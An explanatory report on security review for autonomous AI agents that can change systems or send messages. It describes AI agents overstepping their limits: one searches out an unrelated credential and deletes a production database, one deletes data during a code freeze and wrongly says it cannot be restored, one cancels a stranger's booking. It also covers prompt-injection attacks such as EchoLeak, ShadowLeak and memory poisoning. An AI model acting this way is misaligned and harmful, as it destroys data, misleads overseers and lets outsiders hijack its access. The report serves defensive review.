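# Security review for autonomous AI agents that can write to systems or send messages

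## Agents that act, and what security review means

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. A chatbot can answer a question about an unpaid bill, but an agent can also open the bill, look up the order behind it, pay the supplier and email a confirmation without human input between steps. Companies and public bodies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle paperwork, and AI laboratories run them on their own systems.

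Such an agent needs permission to change things. A write action is any action that changes the state of a system, meaning its data, code, settings, permissions or money. Organisations have long been careful about giving people that permission. Someone who wants administrator rights over a payroll database normally has to explain why and get someone else's approval. The equivalent check for a whole system is a security review, in which people independent of the builders examine the system and decide whether it may run and on what conditions. An agent's reviewers have to work out what can go wrong with it, how to apply a review designed for human administrators to software that picks its own next step, and how to uphold the review when there is pressure to ship.

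The word "agent" has no settled definition, as Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, conceded in a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had already set a usable boundary in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asked only about systems whose actions can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". This includes a program that pays bills but not a chatbot that searches documents and answers questions.

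### Four layers and a loop

Anthropic divides an agent into four layers. The model is the trained AI system that interprets text and selects the next action. Tools are the functions it can call, such as searching tickets, editing a record or sending an email. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, passes on its tool calls and runs it in a loop until the task is done. The execution environment is the laptop, server or container where the agent runs, and its settings determine which files and network addresses the agent can reach.

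Suppose an agent pays a company's approved invoices, and a supplier emails a bill for $4,800. The harness combines the agent's standing instructions, the task and a description of each available tool into one text and sends it to the model. The model outputs a call to the tool that opens attachments. The harness runs the call and adds the contents of the invoice to the text. On the next pass, the model outputs a call to retrieve the matching purchase order, then one to retrieve the supplier's bank details on file, and the harness appends each result.

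If the figures agree, the model produces a call to the payment tool with a payee, an amount and a reference number. The payment system checks the credential sent with the call (a password, key or token that lets its holder use a system) and moves the money. It returns "accepted" or an error. The model reads this result as it read everything before it, then tries again, writes to the supplier or stops.

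In this sequence, the model produces only text. Money moves because the harness forwards the request and the payment system accepts the credential, so an organisation can still stop a bad payment at either point after the model has made a mistake. The model also receives the company's instructions and an outsider's invoice in one stream. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads.

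Each layer has its own kind of control. Developers can train a model to ask when it is unsure or to pause before an irreversible step, but training never makes this fully reliable. At the tool layer, an organisation can apply least privilege, which means giving an account only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The rule also applies within a tool. Anthropic notes that an agent that has to read email need not read all email, and one that makes payments need not be able to pay arbitrary recipients. Every action passes through the harness, so it is the natural place for logs, but OpenAI warns security chiefs in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) that a harness does not by itself isolate anything. Isolation comes from limits the environment places on files and network traffic, which hold whatever the model attempts.

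Most security evaluation still concentrates on the model and how easily someone can trick it. Anthropic argues that this is the wrong place to look when judging how much damage an agent can do. A model that falls for a trick inside a sealed environment with a few narrow tools wastes some time, while the same failure in a model with broad file access and a store of passwords can do serious harm. A company that sells models has some interest in moving attention away from their weaknesses, but government agencies with no such interest have come to the same view. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain say that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. The quality of the model affects how often something goes wrong, which a reviewer still wants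 to know, but it is a weaker guide to how bad the result can be.

### Reading, writing and sending

An agent's tools let it read data without changing it, write changes to a system, and send information to other people by email, chat message or a reply to a customer. A single connection to a helpdesk service may offer all three kinds of access, and OpenAI cautions that approving a familiar service is different from approving every action the service exposes.

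Sending deserves separate treatment from writing because it is harder to undo. An administrator can often restore an overwritten record from a backup, but the recipient of an email keeps it. Reviewers have to classify tools by their effects, because a tool's name doesn't always show whether it writes, sends, or does both. For example, a tool that edits the description of a calendar invitation also sends the new text to everyone invited.

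Letting an agent read data is mostly harmless until the agent can also pass on what it has read. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a member of staff has to approve each reply, they can stop a bad message, but the agent has already read the sensitive records, and the data may leave by another permitted route for which nobody thought to require approval. OpenAI advises limiting both the data an agent can read and the destinations it can reach, and testing tools in combination as well as individually. Access to medical files and the ability to email outsiders may each be acceptable alone, but an agent with both can disclose the files.

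Consequential actions are those with costly, regulated or hard-to-reverse effects. They can be write actions, such as paying a supplier, or messages, such as emailing a customer's account details to the wrong address. Correcting a typing error in a draft is not consequential.

### How widely such agents are in use

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 agent tools that developers published. The tools were created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the leading open standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein sorted them into tools for perception, reasoning and action, counting file editing and email as action. Over those sixteen months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use.

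"Use" here means downloads, for the part of the collection that has download counts, and a download does not prove that an agent called the tool. Software development accounts for 90% of the downloads, so the 65% describes coding agents far better than agents that write to customers. The cause of the rise matters more to a reviewer than the exact figure. Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or an entire computer. A browser does not fit into just one of the categories of reading, writing or sending, because an agent with a browser and a logged-in account can do all three.

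Surveys of employers show agents moving beyond trials in large organisations. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own, which fits the sense used here. However, the figures rely on respondents' descriptions of their own employers and do not show how many of the agents have access to money or production data.

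### One invoice, handled three ways

Organisations already know how to manage the risks of employees and of ordinary software. In August 2026 OpenAI used the example of one invoice with three handlers to explain why neither method carries over unchanged to AI agents.

An employee compares an invoice with the purchase order and the vendor's record, looks for anything odd, and decides whether to pay it or ask about it. Conventional software applies fixed rules quickly and identically each time, and stops when the rules don't cover an input. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use, and adapts when information is missing. All three make the same payment when the invoice is routine.

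While working through the invoices, the agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would hold up its work. The vendor may be on the approved list and the price within the payment limit. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to a manager, and conventional software would stop because no rule covers the case. The agent may pay for the renewal because it infers that doing so would help it finish the task.

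The payment in this story passes every technical check, because the credential is valid, the payee is permitted and the amount is small enough. But renewing a subscription means entering a contract, and nobody gave the agent authority to do that. Employees rely on judgement and a job description to recognise when the payment system allows something the company didn't intend. Conventional software rarely has this problem because a programmer wrote down every path in advance. For an agent, someone has to set the limit explicitly. OpenAI proposes tying authority to the specific task and adding an approval step that the agent does not control, so that routine invoices go through and new commitments wait for a decision.

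The example is only an illustration. Some employees would also renew the subscription and mention it only afterwards. But the agent is fast enough to make the same inference on every invoice it handles before anyone looks at the first.

### How organisations review privileged access

The closest existing model for such limits is how organisations handle privileged access, which lets its holder change systems, data or permissions in ways an ordinary user cannot. Database administrators have it, as do people who manage networks, encryption keys and other people's accounts. The standard reference is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53, a catalogue that gives each control a short code. Seven practices make up the core of the privileged-access model.

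| Practice | What the organisation does | What this is meant to prevent | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written justification | A designated person approves each account for an intended use, and the security plan records the reason for the riskiest access | Access that people hold out of habit and nobody can explain | AC-2, AC-6(3) |
| Narrow scope | Each account gets only the access its tasks require | A mistake or a stolen password reaching unrelated systems | AC-6 |
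| Separation of duties | Different people hold different parts of a sensitive process, and some commands need two approvals | One person committing a fraud and hiding it alone | AC-5, AC-3(2) |
| Time limits | Temporary accounts expire automatically, idle accounts close and sessions end | Forgotten access that an intruder finds later | AC-2(2), AC-2(3), AC-12 |
| Session logs | The system records each use of a privileged function and, where circumstances justify it, the whole session | Misuse that nobody notices or can reconstruct | AC-6(9), AU-14 |
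| Periodic recertification | Somebody checks at set intervals that each privilege is still necessary | Rights piling up as jobs and systems change | AC-2, AC-6(7) |
| Change control | Qualified staff analyse and approve a change before it takes effect | An approved system drifting into one that nobody approved | CM-3, CM-4, CM-5 |

A database administrator who has to repair a payroll table would meet most of these controls in one afternoon. She files a request that names the table and the fault, and the system's owner approves it. She receives a second account, separate from the one she uses for email, that has rights over that table and expires automatically at six o'clock. A colleague confirms the command before it runs. The log goes to a store that another team manages, because NIST wants the people who administer access kept separate from those who administer the audit trail. Even if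 she is honest, these controls limit the damage from a mistake or a stolen password.

NIST control CA-2(1) also requires independent assessors to examine whether the controls work. These assessors must not assess their own work or have a stake in the result. Small organisations that cannot spare such people can have independent experts review the results instead.

Parts of the catalogue apply to agents as written. NIST applies least privilege to users "or processes acting on behalf of users", which fairly describes an agent. Control AC-6(8) addresses programs that run with higher privileges than the people who operate them, because those people indirectly gain powers that nobody assigned to them. An agent that has one broad credential and takes tasks from a hundred members of staff is such a program.

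The catalogue gives much less guidance on how strict to be. NIST leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to recheck privileges or how soon to disable an idle account. An organisation can therefore follow the text closely and still review its agents only once a year, even if their tools change every week.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies want organisations to handle agents within these established frameworks rather than build a separate discipline for AI. They also concede that mechanisms designed for human actors do not always translate well to autonomous agents, and for now they advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Much of the work described above, including paying suppliers, is hard to reconcile with that advice.

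NIST has begun a project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, to select and adjust controls from its own catalogue for particular uses of AI. The project took its present name in October 2026, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. Its proposed uses include single agents and groups of agents. The draft available for comment is an annotated outline from January 2026 that covers predictive AI, so organisations that deploy agents now have to work out for themselves how the controls apply.

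## Attacks that steer an agent through what it reads

Privileged-access controls rely on account holders knowing whose orders to follow. A database administrator would not delete a table because a stranger emailed her an instruction to do so, but an AI agent might. A successful prompt injection therefore lets an outsider use the agent's access. Security teams call anything an outsider could have written or altered "untrusted content", which includes most of what an agent reads when it answers customers or browses the web.

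### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Computer security has faced a version of this problem before. Computers store programs and data in the same memory, and *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces many kinds of attack to that design. In SQL injection, for example, a visitor types a database command into a form on a website and the database runs it. Programmers learned to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

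A language model has no second channel of this kind. It breaks all its input into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and uses all of them together to predict what comes next. Li and colleagues, writing for the AI search company Perplexity, point out that plain text now functions as program code, because it determines which tools an agent calls. The agent also produces and retrieves new text as it works, so nobody can inspect the whole "program" before it runs.

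The obvious fixes have the same problem. In an essay quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan observe that no mechanism marks some tokens as having more authority than others. An attacker can copy any special markers a developer puts around untrusted text, and can claim to be the operator if the model is trained to rank the operator's instructions above everything else.

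Training still helps a great deal. In October, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Sol model resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions, but 97.13% of indirect ones, where the instructions come from outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The lower figure is the relevant one for agents. Both figures measure behavior the model learned from examples, which can fail on inputs unlike those examples, whereas the database's separation of commands from text holds for any input.

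### From an outsider's text to a completed action

Suppose the agent that pays a company's invoices can also edit supplier records. An outsider poses as a supplier and sends a bill containing instructions to replace the bank account on file. Several steps have to happen before the outsider receives any money, and the company can intervene at each one.

| Stage | What happens | What could stop it |
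|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The email reaches the mailbox that the agent reads | A filter that admits bills only from known suppliers' verified addresses |
| Reading | The harness adds the text of the bill to the model's input | A scanner that removes hidden text and flags likely instructions |
| Decision | The model outputs a call to change the bank account | The model's training to ignore instructions in documents |
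| Forwarding | The harness passes the call to the finance system | A check that compares the call with the task, or a person's approval |
| Execution | The finance system accepts the agent's credential and changes the record | A credential with no right to edit bank details |
| Payment | The agent pays the next genuine bill into the new account | A hold on changed accounts until someone telephones the supplier |

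The controls in the first half of this sequence have to recognise an attack, or at least a suspicious sender, and a clever enough attacker can disguise either. The credential and the payment hold do not need to judge whether the text was malicious. If the agent's credential does not permit changes to bank details, the finance system refuses the change however persuasive the bill was.

AI companies also add controls around the model that try to recognize attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing tool calls. Because an attack has to get past both, this is much better than relying on the model alone, although an attack that looks like ordinary business may evade both.

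### EchoLeak and attacks through ordinary content

The best-documented example in a commercial product is EchoLeak, an attack that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can access. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attacker who had no account at the target company, could not ask Copilot questions, and could only send an employee an email.

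The email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about something sensitive. Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with the employee's own material and followed the instructions in it. Its answer included an image link with the sensitive data encoded in its web address. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the address and the data in it to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything.

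Microsoft already had defences at several points along this route. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed external links from answers, and a browser policy blocked images from unapproved domains. The attack got past all of them. The browser policy failed because it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from elsewhere on request.

The attack used automatic image loading to send data out, so Copilot didn't need a tool for sending messages. A reviewer who looked only at Copilot's list of tools would have thought it could only read. To find this route, the reviewer would have had to check what happens to Copilot's output after it leaves the model.

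*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and knew of no attack on a customer. The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions made the agent collect data from the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the provider's servers, so a company that monitored its own browsers and laptops might have seen nothing. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

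Ordinary phishing emails, written to deceive people, can also steer an agent. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested whether email agents would follow links in such messages, using 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing with real malicious links. The experiment combined 11 models with 10 versions of the agent's standing instructions. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first, and 97% when they stressed efficiency.

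That model dates from 2024, so the 97% is a poor guide to current ones. Litvak's other main finding depends less on the model. Agents told to compare the sender's domain with the link's domain caught up to 93.7% of the phishing. When attackers registered one domain and used it for both, the detection rate of agents with such instructions fell by up to half. The models applied the rule correctly, but the attacker controlled the evidence it relied on. Litvak suggests giving agents outside facts to check, such as the age of a domain.

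### Instructions that wait in memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences, a summary of a long document or a method that worked last time. Memory poisoning is an attack that puts misleading content into those notes. Anthropic explains in its submission to NIST that the attack is hard to catch because the agent saves some of the attacker's content during routine work and acts on it much later. By then, any scanner has already cleared the content, and the action looks like normal reasoning from information the agent trusts. An agent can also poison its own memory by saving a mistaken inference and treating it as settled.

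Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, demonstrated the attack on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects AI models to a user's files and messaging apps. They planted an invented policy rule in the agent's memory. In later sessions, the agent refused a harmless request and cited the rule as its reason. This shows that a planted rule can persist across sessions, but the demonstration does not measure how often an attacker would succeed in planting one. Refusing a harmless request does little damage, but the same mechanism could store a false rule about which bank account a supplier uses.

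Deleting the original email or web page does not undo the attack, because the agent now has its own copy. A similar problem arises within a single long session. When the conversation grows too long for the model, the harness asks the model to summarise it and continues from the summary. Willison quotes Schneier and Raghavan's warning that the summary will include the injection, and that discarding the history instead loses everything else the agent needs.

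Summaries can steer a model even when no outsider is involved. Willison says that during training, OpenAI caught some of its models writing instructions to themselves in these summaries, which subverted the models' own behaviour. A reviewer should therefore count saving to memory as a write action. If the organisation records the source of each memory entry, it can find and remove everything derived from a document later found to be malicious.

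### Tools that are malicious or change after approval

Attackers can also reach an agent through its tools. A conventional program that calls a compromised outside service risks running bad code or receiving false data. An agent faces an added risk because a tool's output goes into the model's input, where it can act as an instruction. The model also reads tool descriptions to choose between tools, and Li and colleagues warn that an attacker who can alter a description could lead the agent to choose the wrong tool.

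Deng and colleagues showed a related attack using a skill, a package of instructions and code that extends what an agent can do. They added a malicious skill to OpenClaw that silently replaced a legitimate one, so an ordinary request produced output the attacker controlled. They also cite a large audit that found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-contributed tools. Most of these vulnerabilities are probably accidental, but attackers can exploit those too. The consequences are larger in OpenClaw because plugins run inside the central program and inherit its privileges.

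Many tools run on somebody else's servers, and Anthropic notes in its submission that their operators can change how they behave at any time. A tool that was harmless when the organisation approved it can later return manipulated text or copy conversations, and the agent has no way to tell. The organisation's change control doesn't catch this, because nothing in its own systems has changed. A locally installed tool is safer in this respect, because the organisation can stay on one version and inspect each update before installing it.

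Some attacks on agents bypass the model. Li and colleagues describe a flaw in OpenClaw (CVE-2026-25253) that let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click. The attack didn't depend on any decision by the AI, so a model that resisted every injection would not have stopped it. Agents still need the same software security checks as any other networked program.

### What the early tests established

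Researchers began to measure prompt injection systematically in 2024. AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, gave agents office tasks with simulated tools such as email and a calendar, and placed injected instructions in some of the tools' results. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute used it to test an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack that the institute's testers wrote for that model succeeded 81% of the time.

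Public competitions then brought in many more attackers. One organised by the security company Gray Swan in 2025 drew about 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents, and more than 60,000 of those attacks succeeded. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported on a later competition devoted to instructions hidden in outside content. Their co-authors included people from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the US and British government AI institutes.

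*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A defence that stops existing attacks may therefore do little against an attacker who has studied it.

### Success rates in 2026

On a fixed set of attacks, the best models have become very hard to hijack. Gray Swan built a benchmark from its competitions, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models. The attacks are designed to cause serious harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. According to Anthropic's September system card, a single attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 1.0%. The success rate after 15 attempts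 was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

However, fixed benchmarks age quickly. When Claude Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. In the September card, the rate for the same model was 4.8%. By then, Anthropic's results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The testing arrangements had also changed, so new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

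Anthropic also published results from harder tests. In some of them, Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its failures and trains on the test scenarios. The table gives Fable 5.1's results. "Safeguards" means the probes that look for injected instructions and, in the browser test, also the classifier that blocks dangerous calls.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacks | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
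|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Shade, trained against earlier Claude models | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, same scenarios | A stronger Shade with longer training | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer screen, 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Shade | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
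| Web browsing, 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | No successes |

Against the stronger attacker, the safeguards cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters, but they reduced the number of scenarios with at least one success only from 38 to 36. The second measure matters to an attacker who can keep trying. In some cases, changing the attacker also affected the results more than changing the model did. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 2.68% of attempts with the old Shade attacker and 90.93% with the new one.

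In the coding tests, Anthropic's system passed requests flagged by its cybersecurity classifier to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. That model answered about 64% of the requests in the stronger test, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests. The attack success rate that matters to a buyer is that of the whole product, including any older model that answers in place of the advertised one.

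Anthropic calls the stronger Shade a useful stress test rather than a realistic attack, because real attackers usually do not know the deployment's details and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This reasoning is fair for an agent with private instructions and unusual tools, but weaker for a standard product, since an attacker can subscribe to the same product and practise unseen before sending anything to a target.

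Outside tests also find successful attacks on current models. PromptArmor's benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, uses long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, just as AI companies have an interest in low success rates.

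### Why a low rate per attempt is not enough

Even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed, an attacker who tries repeatedly can have a high chance of getting through. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1−(1−p)^k. At a 1% success rate per attempt, 100 attempts give the attacker about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. At 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach the same chance.

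Real attempts are not independent, and measured success rates usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported in November 2025 that one strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. VentureBeat found a similar pattern in Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen. Without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, where the formula predicts practically 100%.

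This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If an attack always succeeds in one of 100 scenarios and never in the other 99, the average success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after a hundred, because repetition doesn't help where there is no weakness to find. The formula therefore overstates the danger for a fixed mix of scenarios like this one. An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, because later attempts are more likely to succeed.

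The number of targets also matters. If a criminal sends one malicious email to 10,000 companies whose agents each have a 1% chance of obeying it, the attack will succeed on average 100 times, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Each company's risk from that email is small, but the criminal can still profit. A reviewer should therefore ask how many pieces of untrusted content the agent reads in a month, and what a single success would let an attacker do.

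### Two readings of the evidence

The figures give some reason for optimism. In November 2025, a hundred strong attempts hijacked the best available model more than half the time, and some competing models were hijacked up to 92% of the time. By September 2026, the best model was hijacked in 1% of cases after 15 attempts on a broader test. The benchmarks differ, so the exact improvement can't be calculated, but resistance has clearly increased. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers, after Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 scenarios within its own software. As recently as December 2025, OpenAI had conceded that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

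The pessimistic reading is based on differences between the attackers. Attacks developed against an older model failed in the September browser test once the safeguards were on, but an attacker trained on the coding scenarios succeeded in nearly all of them despite the safeguards. Results since January 2025 also support this reading, as attack success rates near zero have repeatedly risen once someone tailored attacks to the defence.

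Both readings can be correct, because they describe different attackers. Better models and scanners should stop most of the crude injections that attackers scatter across web pages, hoping to catch any agent that reads them. They offer much less assurance against a patient attacker with a particular target. An organisation whose agent can move large sums or read valuable secrets should expect targeted attacks and should not depend on the model to resist them.

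### Whether criminals have taken an interest

The number of patient attackers depends partly on how much they can earn. In March 2026, Anthropic told NIST that most attackers could still earn more from phishing or ransomware than from targeting agents. It expected this to change as companies gave agents access to more sensitive data and let them take more consequential actions. Anthropic based its account of the threats mainly on its own research and simulated attacks rather than on incidents.

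The evidence since then is too limited to show whether the change has happened. In a conference talk summarised by Conffab, a speaker said real supply-chain attacks increasingly use prompt injection against AI systems that help build and run software. This fits Anthropic's prediction, but it is one speaker's account rather than a count of incidents. Cross cites an IBM estimate that the average breach through prompt injection costs $5.89 million. If the estimate is sound, such breaches are already causing serious losses, though we cannot tell from a victim's losses how much the attacker earned.

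Researchers discovered both EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, so neither is strong evidence of criminal demand. A company has more control over how attractive a target it is than over that demand. An agent that only sorts incoming bills offers criminals little, but it becomes worth attacking once it has permission to pay those bills.

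## Agents that exceed their task without an attacker

Agents can also go wrong without an attacker, as in the renewed subscription example, where the payment passed every technical check. Anthropic told NIST in March 2026 that security frameworks cover outsiders who attack an AI system and people who deliberately misuse one, but have no category for an agent that works properly, stays within its permissions and still causes harm.

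### What the existing definitions miss

Anthropic gives three examples. In one, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and emails from a particular person. The user means only the messages that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every message that meets either. In another, an agent without email access passes on a message by putting it in a calendar invitation's description. In the third, an agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

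NIST's guide to incident response, SP 800-61, takes its definition of a cybersecurity incident from a 2014 federal law. Anthropic discusses the part of the definition that requires an event to jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". Information is confidential if only permitted people can see it, has integrity if nobody alters it improperly, and is available if people can get it when they need it.

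The calendar message arguably fails both tests. The agent had authority because it used calendar access that the user had granted, and no information was exposed, corrupted or lost. In the salary example, the employer's secret got out without a technical breach of confidentiality, because the agent had permission to read every document it used.

NIST's SP 800-61 gives seven examples of incidents, and each begins with "an attacker". It advises security teams to look mainly for unauthorised access, stolen credentials and unusual network traffic. An agent that holds a valid credential and pursues the wrong goal may produce none of these signs. Anthropic finds similar limits elsewhere in NIST's guidance. One document on attacks against machine learning leaves out failures caused by design flaws, and another on misuse leaves out accidents. A 2024 draft on generative AI listed badly specified goals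 as a risk, but NIST removed the wording from the final version.

The gap is real, though narrower than Anthropic suggests. Under the 2014 law, an event also counts as an incident if it violates security or acceptable use policies. An employer can make the calendar message count by stating in a written policy beforehand that an agent without email access must not contact people by other means, but this only works for routes somebody has thought of. The salary example has a precedent too, since database designers have known for decades that a user can combine permitted queries to work out a forbidden figure.

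Anthropic also says that nothing malfunctioned in its examples. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in describing them this way, and a customer whose agent emptied their mailbox might reasonably call its reading of the request a malfunction. Anthropic concedes that no definition can settle such cases in advance, because the answer depends on what the user wanted and on the consequences. It asks NIST for a shared vocabulary rather than a strict test.

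### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The best-known real case is messier than these examples. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and the database sat on servers run by the hosting company Railway. As the founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, tells it, the sequence was as follows:

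1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes.
2. It ran into a credential that did not match, and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of disk storage.
3. It searched for a credential that would let it do so and found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
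4. It sent Railway a single deletion request. The token was valid for the whole account, and Railway's programming interface (API) did not ask for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production data and its backups, and both disappeared. The deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest of the data.

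Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, later wrote for Railway that the customer was running again with all its data. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data centre fire. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also records a recovery and gives the same date for the deletion. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary, instead reports "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage, and does not mention the recovery. In Crane's post, the 30 hours refers to the time he had been waiting for an answer when he wrote it. The documented harm was therefore a temporary loss of three months of records and, at most, several days of disruption.

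Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab says that tokens for a single workspace or project already existed, but admits that the token creation process did not make it obvious which kind to pick. Neither disputes that a token made for managing domains could delete a production database.

Railway had also built a safeguard that the agent's request bypassed. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Eleven days before the agent's request, another customer had lost a volume through the API, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour window covered only the website. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the window to the API.

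When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed only staging would be affected and had not checked. It also cited a standing rule against destructive commands in git, the system programmers use to track versions of code, though the rule's wording did not mention storage volumes. The reply, which became famous as a confession, is weak evidence about the cause because models write such explanations afterwards, and the explanations may be plausible without being accurate.

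### A code freeze and a gym waitlist

A similar deletion had happened nine months earlier. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the coding service Replit. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change anything. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback feature and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the service would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

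The PocketOS agent searched for a credential, whereas Replit's agent already had the access it needed. Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the model's input. Nothing in the database enforced it, so it worked only as long as the model followed it.

In the third case, an agent cancelled a stranger's place on a gym waitlist. Andrew Bird, from Melbourne, had asked the agent, which used OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6, to book him into popular classes. It found that the gym's booking system would accept reservations far beyond the normal period. It also removed the customer who was first on a waitlist, which moved Bird from fourth to third. The gym's software let users cancel other people's bookings but not make bookings in their names. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that this is why the agent could not put the customer back when Bird told it to.

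The story broke on 10 August, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the event to 30 April. Reports disagree about whether the agent acted before or after Bird asked about the waitlist. The Next Web says it acted before. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the original report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, in which Bird asks whether the agent could move him to the top and the agent then reports the cancellation. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) gives the same order, which is more likely. However, Bird had only asked whether the move was possible and had not told the agent to remove anyone.

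All the details of the case come from Bird's own account. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a copy of a BBC report, he has since deleted his blog post and declined an interview.

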